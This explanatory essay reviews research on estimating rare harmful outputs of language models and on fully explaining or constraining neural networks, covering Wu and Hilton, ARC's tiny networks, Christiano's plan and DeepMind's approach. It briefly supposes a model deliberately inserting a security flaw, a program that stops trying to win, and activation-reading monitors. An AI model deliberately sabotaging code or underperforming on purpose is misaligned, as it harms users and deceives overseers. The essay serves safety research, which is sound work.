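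Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a language model gives a disastrous answer to one input in a billion. The probability that a million random tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. A tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If people sent the model a billion inputs a day from the same distribution, it would give a disastrous answer about once a day. A tester also can't tell from a million clean tests whether the probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰. And an input that is rare in testing may become common later, especially if someone is looking for it.

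In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating these probabilities. They gave three small Transformers random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare output was a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

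One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered source that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p in the original source and q in the altered one, each draw that produces the output counts as p/q, and every other draw counts as zero. The estimate is the average over all draws. Suppose only one input triggers the output, with p = 10⁻⁹, and the altered source draws it half the time. Each of those draws counts as 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the average is 10⁻⁹, which is the output's true probability.

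The other approach is to find a pattern in the model's activations and extrapolate from it. In the best version, Wu and Hilton split each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the output requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in about 32,000 inputs, both will probably appear a couple of times among the real runs. About four of the 4.3 billion artificial runs will then combine them, which gives roughly the right estimate of one in a billion, even if no real input in the sample produced the output.

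Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach in these experiments, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The scores may overstate how well all the methods work, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone worried about a new kind of rare event might have no known probabilities to fit such a curve to.

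Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens in real language models, so its estimate is zero. The independence assumption tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts of the activations can still take extreme values together.

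### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

In *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC also published a set of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a test for anyone trying to understand networks completely. The main examples are recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has 10 weights and only has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. When the numbers are close, its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ can be calculated from the weights. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the network would always be right. They differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, this implies about one error in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to give an estimate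 this precise. Like the calculation for the equality network, this one identifies the inputs on which the network fails.

ARC counts a network as fully understood if its accuracy is no more surprising, given the explanation, than training can account for. It measures surprise in bits, and a yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone the other way costs one bit. The explanation of the 10-weight network costs about 40 bits:

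- 14 for the signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them
- 4 for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger when the numbers are not close
- 22 for the two cases in which they are nearly equal

ARC thinks training plausibly required about that much selection. The same method won't work for much deeper networks, because the number of cases to check grows exponentially with depth.

ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but has not managed to explain one with 432, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number read before the latest one. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to their own, so they have not shown that it uses the same algorithm. ARC would consider it a major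 breakthrough if someone could estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

A network's expected output is easier to estimate when its weights are random than when they are trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for random feed-forward networks with many units in each layer. It lists trained networks as an unsolved problem and predicts that estimating their outputs will require information about how training changed them.

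### ARC's plan

In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, describes the larger plan, which is to explain a model's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then train models to have good predicted behaviour. The plan assumes that everything a computation does has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually take for granted. Christiano thinks this is very likely. The plan also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a training process could search for both. He gives this second assumption less than an even chance. He thinks there is about a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

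The explanations would probably not be algorithms that a person could follow. Replying to a question about chess programs, Christiano says that a good explanation should predict how often a program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program had stopped trying to win in some games, the explanation would give a lower chance of winning in those games but would not include the reason. ARC would therefore be doing the predictive part of algorithmic generalisation without producing the short description that people usually hope to find.

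Someone still has to specify what to predict. One commenter objects that a model's computation can't determine whether an outcome is acceptable, since that depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances. Wu and Hilton's methods have a version of this problem, because they need precise definitions of the inputs and of the bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge, for example, whether a program contains bugs. Christiano proposes estimating the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He admits that this would miss anything investigators could not detect, and that a full solution needs further philosophical work.

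### Building a network around a known algorithm

A trained network may not need explaining if its designers can make sure it runs an algorithm they already know. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this for six problems about graphs (sets of points joined by lines), including finding the shortest route from one point to every other.

Their network gives each point a state from a short fixed list, and updates all the states at every step. Three restrictions keep it close to an ordinary algorithm:

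- After each step, it rounds the activations for every point to one of the allowed states.
- Each point receives a message from exactly one neighbour, rather than an average over several.
- Quantities such as distances stay separate from the states. They can decide which neighbour a point listens to, and the network can only copy them, add them or increase them by one.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on graphs of at most 16 points, showing it the correct states at every step. It then made no mistakes on test graphs of up to 1,600 points. On the shortest-route problem with 1,600 points, the better of two ordinary networks chose the right link for 84.5% of points but got no graph entirely right.

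The restrictions also make a proof possible. A point's next state depends only on its current state, the message it receives and the state of the link, and there are finitely many combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that every combination leads to the state the algorithm requires, and that the network picks neighbours correctly. The result holds for graphs of any size, much as checking the four entries in the table of a parity automaton covers strings of any length. Small errors can't build up in the states because the network rounds them away at every step.

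This is the most complete solution to the problem of approximation, but the designers had to know the algorithm in advance. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova stopped showing the network the algorithm's intermediate states, it never scored perfectly, even on breadth-first search, which visits points in order of their distance from the start. The best networks used their states to record that distance, so a network with k states went wrong at distances above k. The restrictions also rule out some simple operations, such as averaging over all of a point's neighbours in one step.

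Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, allow more freedom. Their networks classify images of textures. Before training, the weights exactly implement the scattering transform, an algorithm that measures how strongly an image varies at different scales and in different directions. It filters the image, takes the size of the result, may repeat these two steps, and then averages over an area. People chose every weight, so the network needs no interpretation at this stage.

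Training then adjusts the filters and lets the network combine colour channels, which the original algorithm handles separately. This is useful because real images don't perfectly fit the algorithm's assumptions. But ordinary training can move the weights until they have no clear relation to the algorithm, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call the algorithmic alignment gap. They therefore add a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. Their limit on the difference between training and test error is roughly proportional to R/√M, where R is the largest distance allowed and M is the number of training images, so halving R lowers the limit about as much as using four times as many images.

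In experiments on four image datasets, the networks that moved less tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Starting from the scattering transform gave the best test accuracy when there were very few training images. The trained filters still looked like those of the original algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its interpretation. Running the original algorithm doesn't reveal the network's answer to a particular image, and the limit on error covers only images from the same source as the training data. Networks with similar weights can also behave differently. For example, changing the two weights of −0.99 in the equality network to −1.01 would make it answer "alike" every time. So Zhang and colleagues' result also requires that small changes to the weights have only small effects on the output.

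### Assurance or evidence about particular suspicions

Some researchers think that interpretability should not aim for general guarantees. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means investigating particular actions rather than trying to prove that a model is safe everywhere. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the developers need to know whether it did so deliberately or by mistake, because the two call for very different responses. The team would look for what drove that action and test competing explanations of it.

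The team's main reason is that interpretability has been good at revealing unexpected facts about models but poor at explaining them completely or precisely. The 432-weight network supports this, as do the heuristics for arithmetic in language models, which involve thousands of neurons. The team also wants to test research often in practice, and believes that partial understanding can already be useful, for example in monitors that read a model's activations and need little compute.

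It adds that most methods explain how a model produces a single token, but current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token in a chain involves a random choice and affects everything after it, so even a perfect account of how the model produces one token would leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

ARC replies that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks that ARC's tiny networks do, so anyone who hopes to explain the large models completely should first be able to explain the small ones. This is a good argument for starting with small models, but it does not show that large models can be explained completely.

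Christiano's argument concerns the possibility that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI systems will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of this at 20–30%. Detecting a problem would then be of limited use, because developers might have no way to fix it. He still values the practical work and understands why others prefer it.

Developers can also only investigate a suspicious action after it has happened. This is acceptable for most faults, since developers can learn from the first case. But Wu and Hilton are concerned with behaviour so harmful that even one occurrence would be unacceptable, so investigating it afterwards would be too late.
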